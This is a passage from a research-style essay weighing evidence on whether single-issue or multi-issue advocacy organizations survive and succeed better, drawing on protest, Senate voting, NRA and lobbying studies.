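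The protest data may exaggerate the danger of specialization because they include only groups that took part in protests a newspaper reported. A group that appeared at only one antinuclear march would look both highly specialized and short-lived, while a group that appeared at thirty protests had far more chances to show a variety of goals. Unless the researchers fully adjusted for how often each group appeared, this alone would make broad groups seem to last longer. It would also be hard to distinguish a group that closed from one that had given up protest for lobbying or one that reporters had stopped noticing. But these problems are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because it is not obvious why they would disappear in concentrated movements.

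Groups may also specialize because they are already struggling. Soule and King found that groups adopted more specialized goals and tactics when they faced more competition, and that concentration led to specialization only among less established groups. If competition also causes groups to disband, specialists could disband at a high rate even if specializing improved their chances of survival. Similarly, people who take heart medicine may die sooner than people who don't, because the people who take it have heart disease.

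Some of the specialists may have closed because they had nothing left to do. The period from 1960 to 1986 includes the end of the Vietnam War, after which a peace group that also campaigned against nuclear weapons could carry on, but one that had opposed only the war could not. Breadth should protect groups in this way, and specialists would look fragile in a study that included the peace movement. But closing after the war ended was hardly a failure. A study of survival should ideally separate groups that won, ran out of money, or merged, since only some of these closures are a reason to avoid a narrow agenda.

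Apart from these problems with the data, both studies could be right because they measured different kinds of breadth. Olzak and Johnson found a higher risk for groups that combined several dissimilar issues, while Soule and King found a higher risk for groups with a narrow range of goals. For example, one environmental group might work only on whales, a second on whales, fishing and ocean pollution, and a third on whales, toxic waste and city parks. If the second group survived longest, its advantage over the first would match Soule and King's result, and its advantage over the third would match Olzak and Johnson's. The best agenda for survival would then be several closely related issues.

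Concentration could also reconcile the two findings. If large general organizations dominated the environmental movement that Olzak and Johnson studied, specialists should have done well there even on Soule and King's account. A founder would then have to consider the rest of the field before choosing an agenda, because a narrow group would make more sense beside two or three large general organizations than among fifty small groups of similar size. A researcher could compare the two explanations by measuring the distance between issues and the concentration of the movement in the same data. If distance is the explanation, groups with closely related issues should do well at any level of concentration.

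Even a clear effect on survival would not show whether a broad or narrow agenda is better for policy. If broad groups had a 6% chance of closing each year and narrow groups had a 4% chance, they would last about 17 and 25 years on average, respectively. A broad group would then need to achieve 1.5 times as much per year to match a narrow group's total. Whether that is realistic depends on the cause, and the chance of lasting twenty years matters much less for a group whose issue will be decided within three.

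### Recruiting from other movements

Groups can attract more people, at least to demonstrations, by appealing to several movements at once. Heaney and Rojas tested this on the US movement against the wars that followed the September 11 attacks, partly by surveying people at its protests. They compared organizations that had a purely antiwar identity with hybrid organizations such as Code Pink, which combines feminism and opposition to war.

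People who had been active in other movements were more likely to join the hybrids than people who had not. This supports the prediction that a hybrid's additional recruits will come from the movements it connects.

Heaney and Rojas also mapped a co-contact network, which links organizations that contacted the same people. If an antiwar group, a union and a women's group all urged the same person to attend a march, each would be linked to the other two. An organization is central to the network if it has many such links, meaning that the people it contacts also hear from many other groups. Hybrids were more central than other organizations and recruited significantly more people to demonstrations as a result.

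Heaney and Rojas did not find the "illegitimacy discount" that the theory of category spanning predicts, perhaps because the audiences differed. The securities analysts in Zuckerman's research had to compare companies, whereas a protester can go to a march without comparing its organizers with other groups. Many antiwar protesters also had experience of other movements, so they probably found it easy to understand a group that combined two movements.

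It is less clear that being a hybrid caused the better recruitment. Experienced organizers with contacts in several movements may be more likely to found hybrids, and those contacts could put any organization at the center of a network. A peace group that announced a feminist identity without having any feminist organizers might gain very little. The result also concerns turnout at demonstrations, which requires less commitment than paying dues for years or attending weekly meetings.

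Changes in a war's prominence could explain how hybrids can recruit well even if organizations with distant issues tend to close sooner. While a war is in the news, people from many movements are willing to march against it, and an organization with links to all of them can bring out large numbers. When the war becomes less prominent, those people may return to the movements they came from. An organization with a smaller but more committed base might then be more likely to survive. Heaney and Rojas studied recruitment during one wave of protest, while Olzak and Johnson studied which organizations survived, so neither result rules out the other.

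Like the Million Mom March, a hybrid antiwar group can keep to a single issue. It can appeal to women, veterans or trade unionists without taking a position on abortion, military pensions or the minimum wage. Its success is therefore not direct evidence that a wider agenda helps.

### Breadth in a whole movement

In *Crossing Categorical Boundaries* (2019), Dan Wang, Hayagreeva Rao and Sarah Soule studied when organizations at US protests between 1960 and 1995 borrowed claims from other movements, as an environmental group would if it marched for disarmament. Groups were less likely to borrow claims when their own movement was cohesive and focused, meaning that its organizations broadly agreed on a small set of core claims. When groups did borrow, they tended to take claims from movements that were also cohesive and focused.

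If groups in divided movements are more likely to take on additional issues, comparing them with groups that did not is difficult, because any lower success afterward may be due to the earlier division. A fair test would compare groups within the same movement at the same time. The pattern would also suggest that groups don't choose additional causes at random. An organization whose own movement cannot agree on what it wants may be drawn to a cause whose supporters already agree.

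A movement can also cover many issues without containing any multi-issue organizations. Five groups could each take one subject, such as voting, schools, jobs, housing or policing, or all five could work on everything. The movement covers the same issues in both cases, but its organizations differ from one another only in the first. In *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement*, Susan Olzak and Emily Ryo (2007) found that variety in the goals and tactics of Black civil rights organizations raised the movement's level of protest and its chances of getting the policies it wanted.

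This result is encouraging for a founder who wants to start a specialized group on a subject the rest of the movement has neglected. The new group makes the movement broader while staying narrow itself, and its supporters can still join other organizations for their other concerns. The result does not show that each existing organization should have worked on more issues. If every civil rights group had widened its agenda to cover all the movement's goals, the variety among the groups would have fallen.

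## The National Rifle Association and votes in the US Senate

Gamson's data suggest that focused groups win more often, but they don't show how such a group gets politicians to side with it when most voters disagree. In the case of American gun laws, one explanation is that few people choose a candidate because of the issue, and for decades most of those who did opposed gun control.

### How a minority can outweigh a majority

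Suppose a state has 100,000 voters, and 65,000 of them favor gun control, but only 2% of those, or 1,300 people, would change their vote over it. The other 35,000 oppose it, and 10% of them, or 3,500, would change their vote. A senator who backs gun control gains 1,300 votes and loses 3,500, a net loss of 2,200, despite agreeing with nearly two-thirds of the state. A senator who expects to win by only 1,000 votes cannot ignore that loss, though one who expects to win by 20,000 can. Single-issue voters are people who choose a candidate based on one issue, whatever the candidate's other positions. The Anti-Saloon League used similar arithmetic in its campaign against alcohol in the early twentieth century.

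Suppose the gun group advising those 3,500 voters also starts campaigning for lower immigration, and endorses only candidates who agree with it on both issues. If 40% of its followers disagree about immigration and stop taking its advice, the bloc shrinks to 2,100 and the senator's net loss from backing gun control falls to 800 votes. If about 63% stopped, the net loss would be roughly zero.

Some of those who left might still vote on guns without the group's advice, so the damage may be smaller than in the example. But even if nobody leaves, the wider agenda reduces the group's leverage over some senators. A senator who favors immigration will now lose the group's endorsement however they vote on guns, so the endorsement gives them no reason to vote the group's way. The group keeps its leverage only over senators who might accept both demands, and most of them probably belong to the same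 party.

The second issue could also bring in new voters to replace those who left, but a group takes the least risk when it adds an issue its members already agree on.

### Senators close to re-election

Bouton, Conconi and colleagues (2019), in *The Tyranny of the Single Minded*, developed a model of this mechanism and tested it on votes in the US Senate. In the model, a senator votes on an issue twice, once early in the term and once shortly before the election. The senator wants to be re-elected but also prefers to vote according to their convictions. Most voters ignore the issue, so what matters is the difference in strength between the two minorities that care about it:

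Δ = n₁α₁ − n₂α₂

For gun control, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the minorities against and for it, and α₁ and α₂ measure how much each one cares. If every vote against conviction costs the senator the same amount, a senator who favors gun control will still vote against it when

γχΔ > θc

Here χ is the chance that a voter knows how the senator voted, and γ is how strongly voters' reactions affect the chance of re-election. c is the loss a senator suffers from voting against conviction, and θ is the weight the senator gives that loss. Voters know more about recent votes, so χ is higher for votes late in the term.

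Suppose 40% of voters remember a vote the senator casts early in the term, 80% remember one cast late, and the senator is willing to lose up to 1,000 votes to follow their convictions. With the original gun bloc, the senator would lose 880 votes by backing gun control early and 1,760 by backing it late, so they will back it early and oppose it late. If the bloc's net strength were 3,000, the senator would lose 1,200 votes even by backing gun control early, and would oppose it throughout. After the group adds immigration, the senator would lose only 640 votes by backing gun control late, and can back it throughout.

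The model therefore predicts that Democrats will move toward gun rights as elections approach. It also predicts that Republicans will move toward environmental regulation, because no equally intense minority opposes environmentalists. It predicts that neither party will move on abortion, where the two minorities are about equally strong.

The Senate is a good place to test this because senators serve six-year terms and a third of them face election every two years, so on any vote some are close to an election and others are not. Bouton and colleagues compared senators in the last two years of their terms with the rest, and individual senators with themselves at different times. They took their lists of votes from Gun Owners of America, the League of Conservation Voters and the National Right to Life Committee.

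| Issue | Roll calls | Shift near elections | Comparing senators | Same senator over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns, 1994–2012 | 15 | Democrats, toward gun rights | 7.0 to 8.5 points | About 10 points |
| Environment, 1971–2012 | 397 | Republicans, toward regulation | 1.7 to 2.2 points | 1.3 to 1.4 points |
| Abortion, 1997–2012 | 51 | Neither party | None detected | None detected |

Republican senators were about 42 percentage points more likely than Democrats to vote for gun rights, so a shift of 10 points is nearly a quarter of the gap between the parties. But if 17 of 50 Democratic senators were close to an election, the shift would add fewer than two votes, enough to decide only close votes. Comparing senators near an election with those further from one also misses some of the influence of gun-rights voters, because a senator from a state with a very strong pro-gun minority may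 vote for gun rights throughout the term.

*Guns and Votes* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2014) had already reported the pattern for guns, so the other two issues provided a partly independent check. The gun result still depends on only 15 roll calls. It is statistically significant at the 5% level when each senator is compared with themselves, but only at the 10% level in most comparisons between senators.

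The shifts appeared only among senators who were seeking re-election and had won their last election by less than about 42 points, the cutoff for a safe seat. This fits the model, but of the 83 senators in the gun data, Bouton and colleagues counted only 14 as retiring at some point and 14 as having a safe seat, too few to rule out a sizable shift among them.

Bouton and colleagues used subscriptions to two NRA magazines to measure the size of the gun-owning minority in each state, and found that Democrats shifted only where subscriptions were neither very low nor very high.

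The abortion result is harder to interpret. The estimates for individual Democrats rule out a shift close to 10 points, but not one as small as the Republican shift on the environment. Senators may also have stronger convictions about abortion, on which the parties were 72 points apart, and so be less willing to compromise to win votes. The balance between the two minorities may have changed since 2012. A Gallup poll reported in Axios' *Record share of U.S. voters back abortion rights* (2024) found that a record 32% of voters would only support candidates who shared their views on abortion, after that share rose among voters who wanted it to be legal. If supporters of abortion rights are now the stronger minority, the model predicts that Republicans will move toward their position before elections.

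Money alone is unlikely to explain the gun result, since lobbyists spent only about 2% as much on guns as on health or on finance. But senators also need donations most when an election is near, so the timing of their votes cannot fully separate the influence of donors from that of voters.

The study measures the power of single-issue voters, who don't have to belong to single-issue organizations. Its measure of environmentalists' strength includes members of Greenpeace and the Sierra Club, which work on various environmental problems. Bouton and colleagues suggest that single-issue groups help by telling their members how politicians voted and reminding politicians that those members vote on one issue, but did not test this. The mechanism also requires many single-issue voters to begin with. A group that lacks them, as most AI safety groups probably do, won't gain this power just by focusing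 on one issue.

### How the NRA built its bloc

The NRA spent decades cultivating voters of this kind. In Good Authority's *This is how the NRA politically weaponized its membership* (2017), the political scientist Matthew Lacombe argues that the NRA gave gun owners a shared identity and then presented gun control as an attack on it. The NRA's shooting and training programs drew more than a million participants a year, and it used its magazine, *American Rifleman*, to tell readers what kind of people gun owners were.

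Lacombe examined the magazine's editorials on gun control from 1930 to 2008. According to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, 80% of the 422 editorials promoted a political identity for gun owners, with descriptions such as "law-abiding" and "patriotic". Nearly three-quarters presented regulation as a threat to that identity.

He also read more than 3,200 letters about guns in four newspapers. Nearly two-thirds of the letters against gun control used similar language about identity, compared with far fewer than half of those in favor. When the themes of the editorials changed, the letters changed too. This suggests that the NRA influenced its supporters, although its editors could also have picked up ideas from them.

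A survey by Lacombe and Howat found that people who had contact with the NRA identified more strongly as gun owners. This identity predicted whether they would act against gun regulations, regardless of whether they owned a gun. But people who already feel strongly about guns are more likely to seek out the NRA.

Comparisons of political activity have the same problem, because some NRA members would have contacted public officials even if they hadn't joined. In 2017, the Pew Research Center found that 21% of gun owners had ever contacted a public official about gun policy, compared with 12% of other adults. Among gun owners who belonged to the NRA, the figure was around 46%, according to Pacific Standard.

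The training programs were also the kind of service Olson described, so they should have given the NRA some protection when it took up issues other than guns.

### What its endorsements were worth

*The Impact of Political Interests in the 1994 and 1996 Congressional Elections* (Kenny, McBurnett and Bordua, 2004) estimated the effect of NRA endorsements on candidates' vote share in contested House races. In 1994, when Republicans won control of the House, an endorsement particularly helped Republican challengers. It helped Republican incumbents somewhat and Democrats much less. In 1996 the effects were much smaller for everyone.

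Hardy (2007), in *Economists probe question of NRA electoral power*, cites a paper by the same three researchers in which each 10,000 NRA members in a district were associated with a 5% gain in votes for the NRA-endorsed candidate in 1994. But NRA members may have been most numerous in districts that were already turning against the Democrats. Congress had banned many semi-automatic weapons that year, and gun owners might have punished Democrats for it even without an endorsement.

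The journalist Paul Waldman later analyzed four more elections. Truthout's *The Myth of NRA Dominance Part II* reports that he found a gain of about two points for Republican challengers and no meaningful effect for anyone else. Even the two points may be too high, since Republican challengers received only 5% of the NRA's endorsements and the NRA probably chose ones with a good chance of winning.

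Single-issue voters can be powerful even if endorsements are not, so these results need not conflict with the Senate evidence. Many gun owners already know where the candidates stand. Politicians may also adopt the NRA's position early enough that an endorsement makes no difference. WNYC's *How Much Does the NRA Influence Elections?* describes five Ohio districts in 2010 where both the Democrat and the Republican had an "A" rating from the NRA, so more than a quarter of the state's delegation would side with it whoever won. A study of vote shares would find no benefit from the NRA's endorsement in those races, even though the NRA had already got what it wanted.

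A single-issue group can win this way because candidates of either party can earn its top rating. If the NRA had also graded candidates on immigration and taxes, few Democrats could have earned an "A".

### Joining the conservative coalition

The NRA moved closer to the Republican Party over several decades. Activist members took control at its 1977 meeting, in what became known as the Revolt at Cincinnati, and in 1980 it endorsed Ronald Reagan for president. Its political action committee's income grew from $3.7 million in 1989–90 to $6.8 million in 1993–94, according to The American Prospect (2001), while the committee's spending increasingly favored Republicans. Later, the NRA joined what its president, Charlton Heston, called a "cultural war". *From the Gun War to the Culture War*, a report by the Violence Policy Center, a gun-control group, describes this as an expansion from gun rights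 into the defense of conservative values.

The alliance brought the NRA policy gains. Lacombe (2021), in *A Culmination and a Crossroads*, writes that gun control often had no chance of passing when Republicans controlled any part of the federal government. The NRA no longer had to mobilize its members against every bill, and it also won looser gun laws.

Lacombe attributes the NRA's wider rhetoric partly to this success. When a group that recruits by warning of threats keeps winning, the threats become less believable. The NRA responded by exaggerating the threats to gun rights and adding others, such as socialism, the media and the United Nations. This let it keep alarming its members even when Congress was not considering any gun bills.

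The NRA mainly widened its arguments and alliances. Its legislative work still focused almost exclusively on guns, according to a 2012 *Slate* article that Bouton and colleagues quote. But an organization whose presenters attack immigration policy will seem to have a position on immigration, and supporters who disagree may react much as if it had lobbied for that position.

The NRA showed little sign of weakness in 2016. It spent over $30 million supporting Donald Trump's successful campaign. Its lobbying arm, NRA-ILA (2016), celebrated a *Washington Post* report on a survey in which Washington lobbyists and other government relations professionals ranked the NRA as the most effective organization at affecting public policy. The NRA had by then been allied with Republicans for over three decades, so the alliance clearly did not destroy its influence quickly.

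The NRA's online channel, NRATV, covered topics even further removed from guns. In one segment, the presenter Dana Loesch attacked a children's program for diversifying its characters, while the screen showed Thomas the Tank Engine trains in Ku Klux Klan hoods. In KUNC's *By Closing Its Video Channel, NRA Signals A Return To Core Mission* (2019), the sociologist David Yamane says that supporting Trump and linking guns to immigration and LGBT issues drove away many members and discouraged others from joining. The NRA stopped producing live programs for the channel in June 2019. Its chief executive, Wayne LaPierre, said that many members thought the channel's messages had become "too far removed from our core mission" (UPI, 2019).

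### Widening, scandal and decline

Blaming NRATV's content was convenient for LaPierre, because the NRA was then in court against Ackerman McQueen, the advertising firm that made it. In NHPR's *Turmoil At The NRA*, a board member also complains that the channel went off topic and says Ackerman McQueen was responsible. The complaints may still have been genuine.

The NRA already had financial problems. In 2016 it spent about $413 million and took in about $367 million, according to Ballotpedia. According to reporting quoted by WBUR (2019), gun education, safety and training had fallen to less than 10% of its budget, while spending on messaging had risen substantially. The NRA was neglecting services that might have helped it keep members.

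New York's attorney general then accused LaPierre and other NRA leaders of tens of millions of dollars in improper spending, including on private jets and luxurious meals, and sued to dissolve the organization. The NRA declared bankruptcy in early 2021, possibly to avoid the lawsuit. Jonathan Goldstein, the chairman of its finance committee, recalls in *Inside NRA 2.0* (Weingarten, 2026) that the NRA spent tens of millions on legal fees without oversight. LaPierre eventually left, and membership and revenue fell.

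Scandal probably caused more of the departures than the wider agenda did. Many conservatives and committed gun-rights activists also turned against the leadership, which would be surprising if people had left mainly because they disliked conservative politics. Save the Second, a group of NRA members who wanted the organization to fight harder for gun rights, told Michigan Public (2021) that members were leaving "in droves" because of negligence and possible plundering by its leaders. A YouTube presenter with 4.2 million subscribers dropped the NRA over the financial controversies. Other gun-rights organizations, such as the Firearms Policy Coalition, grew at the NRA's expense, which suggests that many gun owners had lost faith in it but still cared about gun rights.

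The NRA's wider agenda may have kept more people from joining than it led to quit, a loss that a count of people who quit would not include. During the pandemic, many women, Black Americans and Democrats bought their first guns. Some had taken part in the protests against police violence that the NRA described as mob rule. In Lacombe's view, the NRA's politics left it badly placed to recruit these new gun owners just when it needed new members.

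The two causes also overlap, because the contractor that produced the culture-war programs was at the center of the financial dispute. Annual membership figures broken down by party would be better evidence. They would suggest that politics was the cause if membership fell among Democrats and independents before 2019, and mismanagement if it fell among all groups after the scandal broke. The legal costs are weak evidence about the effects of a broad agenda, because a single-issue organization with the same managers could have run up similar bills.

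### Stronger opponents

The NRA would have lost some of its advantage even with honest managers and a narrow agenda, because its opponents became better organized. After a gunman murdered 20 children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, new gun-control groups emerged, including Everytown for Gun Safety and Giffords. Both are well-funded single-issue organizations. Lacombe reports in *The Changing Electoral Dynamics of Guns* that supporters of gun control are now more politically active than their opponents by at least some measures. He thinks this contributed to the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act of 2022, the first new federal gun law in decades.

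In the example of 100,000 voters, the gun bloc's advantage would disappear if the share of gun-control supporters who voted on the issue rose from 2% to about 5.4%. Surveys suggest the difference in intensity has narrowed. In 2023, PRRI's *Who Thinks Their Freedoms to Buy or Own a Gun Are Restricted* found that 41% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats said they would vote only for a candidate who shared their views on gun laws. These figures probably exaggerate how many votes are at stake, because most partisans already agree with their own party's candidates.

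The NRA's closeness to one party probably made matters worse. It once supported a fair number of Democrats who favored gun rights, but by the 2024 election it supported almost none. Democrats therefore had little to gain from accommodating it, and many are now proud of an "F" rating. Bouton and colleagues found that the NRA made Democrats hesitate before elections in votes up to 2012, but it has since lost much of its ability to do so.

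The NRA's decline did not undo its policy gains. Many states had loosened their gun laws and courts had expanded gun rights, though only 10% of Americans wanted less strict laws on gun sales in a Gallup poll reported by FOX 29's *Most Americans still support stricter gun laws, assault weapons ban* (2024). The alliance with Republicans may have helped gun rights but hurt the NRA's future.

### The NRA in 2026

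The organization has since tried to return to its core work. In *We Need to Stand Tall Together*, published in American Rifleman, executive vice president Doug Hamlin wrote that he was refocusing it on shooting competitions and on legal and legislative fights over gun rights. But the recovery has been difficult, and in June 2026 the NRA was still in dispute with its former foundation (Petrolino, 2026, *NRA (1791) Foundation Names Their Trustees*). On November 30, *NRA Executive Vice President Hamlin to Retire* (Petrolino, 2026) reported that Hamlin was leaving and credited him with stabilizing the organization.

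Gun groups also appear to have lost influence within the Republican Party. Giffords' *The Gun Lobby's Influence Over GOP Nominating Contests Has Collapsed* (2026) examines two primaries that May. Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky, a favorite of gun-rights groups, lost after they gave him $2,000 and ran no ads for him. In Texas, the same groups had promised to punish Senator John Cornyn for helping to write the 2022 gun law, but they ran no ads against him. In Giffords' poll of Texas Republican primary voters, gun rights ranked tenth of 11 issues, and only 5% recalled hearing about Cornyn's work on the law during the campaign.

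Two primaries are weak evidence that the gun lobby's power has generally collapsed, and Giffords wants Republicans to believe that they can safely defy it. Massie had also fallen out with Trump, who backed his opponent. A gun group allied with Trump's party would have had to oppose the party's leader if it spent heavily to save Massie. A group with no party ties would have found it easier to defend him solely for his position on guns.

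## Lobbying studies: specialists, generalists and their alliances

Few advocacy organizations have a bloc of voters like the NRA's. Most have to persuade officials who would lose little by ignoring them, and they compete with thousands of other groups for those officials' time. Researchers have used lobbying records and interviews to learn how many organizations lobby on each issue and which of them get what they want. They have learned less about whether specialists do better than generalists.

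### Quiet issues and crowded ones

In 1990 William Browne, who had applied the idea of niches to lobbying, published data on 402 issues that American agricultural groups worked on. *Interest Niches and Policy Bandwagons* (Baumgartner and Leech, 2001) reports that 92% of these issues affected only a particular commodity, product or stage of food production. Most of the groups concentrated on such issues and tried to avoid conflict.

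Agriculture might be unusual, so Baumgartner and Leech looked at lobbying of every kind. From about 19,000 reports that lobbying organizations and firms filed under a federal disclosure law in 1996, they drew a random sample of 137 issues, weighted toward those with more lobbying. The median issue attracted 15 groups. Twenty-three issues, including how to handle cesium waste, attracted only one group, while one spending bill attracted 1,788. The 5% of issues with the most lobbying accounted for more than 45% of the total, and the half with the least accounted for less than 3%.

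Researchers who choose issues from the news get a different impression. Baumgartner and Leech cite a study by John Heinz and colleagues that found conflict between groups on all 80 of its issues, but journals covering national policy had already given those issues considerable attention.

A lack of competition can make a small change easier to win, but advocacy organizations rarely seem to work on the quietest issues. On the 32 issues that attracted only one or two groups, just one of the 41 participants was a citizen group or other nonprofit. Such organizations made up 11% of participants on issues with three to ten groups, and 9% on the most crowded issues. The low figure for the quietest issues may be partly luck, since even if the true share were 9%, a sample of 41 participants would include one or none about a tenth of the time. But there is also good reason to expect a low figure. A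 company may want an exemption that nobody else would notice, while an advocacy organization usually wants a rule change that would cost other people money, which gives those people a reason to hire a lobbyist.

The disclosure reports record lobbying activity but not its results, so they cannot show how often a lone lobbyist succeeded. They also leave out organizations that spent less than about $20,500 on lobbying in six months, and all campaigns aimed at the public, so they miss much of what small advocacy organizations do.

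A group with a long agenda can also work on only a small part of it at any one time. A lobbyist for a major labor union told the researchers that half of the union's lobbying staff had spent more than a year on trade with China. Before that, the union had focused in the same way on a trade agreement with Mexico and Canada and on President Clinton's health care plan. Hundreds of issues concerned the union, but it took up one large issue after another and neglected most of the rest.

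### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry, Leech and two colleagues interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and government officials between 1999 and 2002. They asked randomly chosen lobbyists to name the last issue they had worked on, which produced 98 issues, from health care reform to the retirement age of airline pilots. On each issue they identified the "sides", each made up of everyone who wanted the same outcome, whether or not they worked together. A side could include officials. The researchers then tracked what happened for about four years.

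Policy had not changed on most of the issues, 68 of them after two years and 58 after four. When policy did change, it tended to change a lot. After four years, it had changed significantly on 27 issues and modestly on 13.

Based on these figures, breadth may have one advantage. At that rate, an organization with one issue has a 41% chance of seeing policy change on it within four years, while an organization with four unrelated issues has an 88% chance of seeing change on at least one. The broader organization would still need enough staff to act when the opportunity came, and the change might be for the worse. It would also need patience, since on 62 of the 98 issues, lobbying had begun before the two-year period in which the researchers first studied them and continued after it.

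A group's resources were poor predictors of its success. The correlation between the two ranged from −0.04 to 0.08, depending on the resource and the measure of success, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The side with more of a given resource, such as lobbying money, members or allies in government, won between 45% and 56% of the time.

Baumgartner and colleagues give several reasons for this. Wealthy groups attract wealthy opponents and often ally with poor groups, which then share their victories and defeats. Existing policy may also reflect what wealthy groups won earlier. A large advantage in wealth did seem to help defenders of existing policy, who kept it in place on six of the seven issues where they were much richer than their challengers. Much richer challengers won changes on five of 12 issues, about the same rate of change as across all 98 issues.

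Baumgartner and colleagues write little about specialists, but they describe citizen groups as "spread thin" when they face industry lobbies that work on one subject all year. The American Petroleum Institute, for example, had about 270 staff and a budget of $42 million, and dealt only with petroleum. Still, it is unclear how much a specialist gains by concentrating staff and money on one issue if these barely predict who wins.

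The researchers measured agenda breadth only as one of ten items in an index of resources. They counted the issue areas in which a side's members had registered to lobby, and a longer agenda raised the side's score just as a larger budget did. The index had a correlation of only 0.08 with success, and nobody can tell from it whether breadth itself helped, hurt or made no difference.

Sides with more allies from *Fortune* magazine's list of the 25 most powerful lobbying organizations were no more likely to win either. The list, which *Fortune* used to publish, was based on a survey of Washington insiders. It included single-issue groups such as the NRA and the National Right to Life Committee, as well as organizations with wide agendas such as the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. This finding is a reason to be cautious about the similar survey that ranked the NRA as the most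 effective organization in 2016.

Baumgartner and colleagues also cite Mark Smith's study of the US Chamber of Commerce, which found that the Chamber was largely unable to get what it wanted. The Chamber represents businesses of all sizes in many industries, so it can take strong positions only on matters that unite them, such as labor law and health care costs, and these tend to unite its opponents too. Olson had similar doubts about groups representing business as a whole. The Chamber's difficulty comes from its varied membership rather than a long list of issues, but a multi-issue advocacy organization could face the same problem if each issue brought in different members.

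### Why nobody has compared them directly

No study appears to directly compare the lobbying success of single-issue and multi-issue advocacy organizations. The Washington data would be hard to use for this, because a specialist and a generalist on the same side both win or both lose. A researcher would have to compare sides made up mostly of specialists with sides made up mostly of generalists, or trace particular clauses in a law to the groups that asked for them.

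Some evidence suggests that interests whose agendas fall under one congressional committee have more allies on the committees that matter to them than interests whose agendas span several. Such allies may be useful, since support from committee leaders and senior agency officials was one of the few advantages that correlated with success in the Washington study, though only weakly (0.10 to 0.18). But legislators often seek seats on committees whose subjects they already care about, so a specialist could have many allies there without having persuaded any of them.

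Recent work on wider agendas, such as that of Crosson and colleagues, has mostly addressed other questions. A 2026 conference paper, *Polarization Motivates Agenda Diversity*, examines what happens to an issue when groups add it to their agendas. It reports that interest groups have become active on election administration, which lies outside their missions, and that their involvement has affected how politicized elections are.

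### Allies who differ

A single-issue organization can also stay narrow and ally with groups that work on other issues, as many opponents of a federal override of state AI laws did in 2025. Such alliances can make up for a lack of money. ACT UP, an AIDS protest group, had no lobbyists and, according to its website, no paid staff. Around 2000 it wanted the United States to allow generic versions of patented AIDS drugs for use in Africa. Its main opponent was the drug industry's trade association, but many other citizen groups supported ACT UP, which made the contest much less lopsided. Congress dropped the proposal from a trade bill, but President Clinton put it into effect by executive order. His support probably mattered more than the size of the alliance, since Baumgartner and colleagues found that the side the administration took usually won.

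AIDS groups usually fought drug companies over prices, but they joined the companies in asking Congress for more money to buy drugs for patients without adequate insurance. Each company contributed $5,000 to the campaign and each activist group $500. Congress provided additional funding for the drugs.

The political scientist Geoff Lorenz tested whether such alliances help bills get through congressional committees, where most bills die. In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, he summarizes his analysis of interest groups' public positions on more than 4,700 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014. Committees were more likely to consider bills whose supporters came from many different industries and causes. Other things being equal, large coalitions did less well than small ones, and campaign contributions made no detectable difference. Diverse support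 helped more when different parties controlled parts of the government. Lorenz calls the effect substantial but gives no figure in the summary.

Lorenz's explanation is that committee chairs have little time and prefer bills that can pass. A diverse coalition has connections to many legislators' districts, so its support suggests that a bill can pass. Lorenz also draws on a book in which Robin Phinney argues that diversity makes coalitions more persuasive. But some of the causation could run the other way. Groups may be more willing to endorse a bill that already looks likely to advance, and a bill with wide benefits will attract varied supporters even if nobody organizes them.

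Federal agencies may respond to diversity too. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) examined comments co-signed by several organizations on nearly 350 rules that agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favored recommendations from coalitions of different kinds of organizations, but not from bipartisan or business-dominated coalitions. This suggests that the type of diversity matters. As with bills in Congress, some recommendations may have attracted a wide range of signatures because they were sensible, and agencies might have adopted them anyway.

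On the Washington issues, by contrast, sides that mixed business and citizen groups did worse than sides dominated by either type. Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues (2010) report this in *Advocates and Interest Representation in Policy Debates*. They classified each side by the types of organizations on it and estimated its chance of at least partial success after four years, adjusting for resources, opposition and other factors.

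| Main organizations on the side | Challenging existing policy | Defending existing policy |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 52% | 86% |
| Citizen groups | 49% | 84% |
| A mix of the two | 21% | 58% |

These gaps are large but uncertain. The estimates are based on only 122 sides, and the differences fall just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. After two years, there was no significant difference. Hojnacki and colleagues suggest that mixed sides may have broad but shallow support. An issue that unites a bank and a consumer group may be a low priority for both, so neither works very hard on it.

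Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues (2007), in *Does Money Buy Power?*, describe a campaign that fits both this result and Lorenz's. In 1999 telephone companies set out to abolish a 3% federal tax on phone bills. They recruited consumer groups and organizations representing Mexican Americans, until nearly 100 groups supported the repeal and none opposed it. The repeal passed the House of Representatives in May 2000 with only two votes against, but Senate leaders had other priorities and postponed it. Supporters attached it to a spending bill, which the president vetoed for other reasons. By the next Congress, the budget surplus that had made the tax cut affordable was gone. Wide support helped the bill advance but did not make it urgent for Senate leaders.

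The studies also define diversity differently. A coalition of oil companies, farmers and airlines is diverse by Lorenz's definition because it represents several industries, but Hojnacki and colleagues would probably classify it as a business side. Lorenz measured whether a committee considered a bill, while Hojnacki and colleagues measured whether policy ended up closer to what a side wanted. Diverse allies could therefore help a group get a bill considered in committee and still be associated with a poor final result.

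This is moderately good evidence that allies from other fields help a single-issue organization get attention, and weaker evidence that they help it win. It isn't evidence that staying narrow is better. None of these researchers compared coalitions of specialists with coalitions of generalists, and four multi-issue organizations can form as diverse a coalition as four single-issue ones.

### Specialists who rely on one another

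Dividing up the work can also benefit groups within a single movement. For *Niche Activism*, Levitsky (2007) interviewed 31 founders and leaders of 15 gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender organizations in Chicago. Some groups went to court, while others lobbied, protested, or supported people of a particular background. Most of the activists thought an organization should become very good at one thing and leave the rest to others. Rick Garcia, who ran the lobbying group Equality Illinois, had been active in the 1970s, when each gay organization was expected to do a bit of everything. He considered specialization a great improvement.

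The groups relied on one another's skills. Lambda Legal, which brought test cases, advised an education group on anti-discrimination policies for schools. The education group told school officials about a harassment lawsuit Lambda had won, to warn them of the legal risks. A community center supplied figures on violence and discrimination to a transgender group, which used them to argue for new laws.

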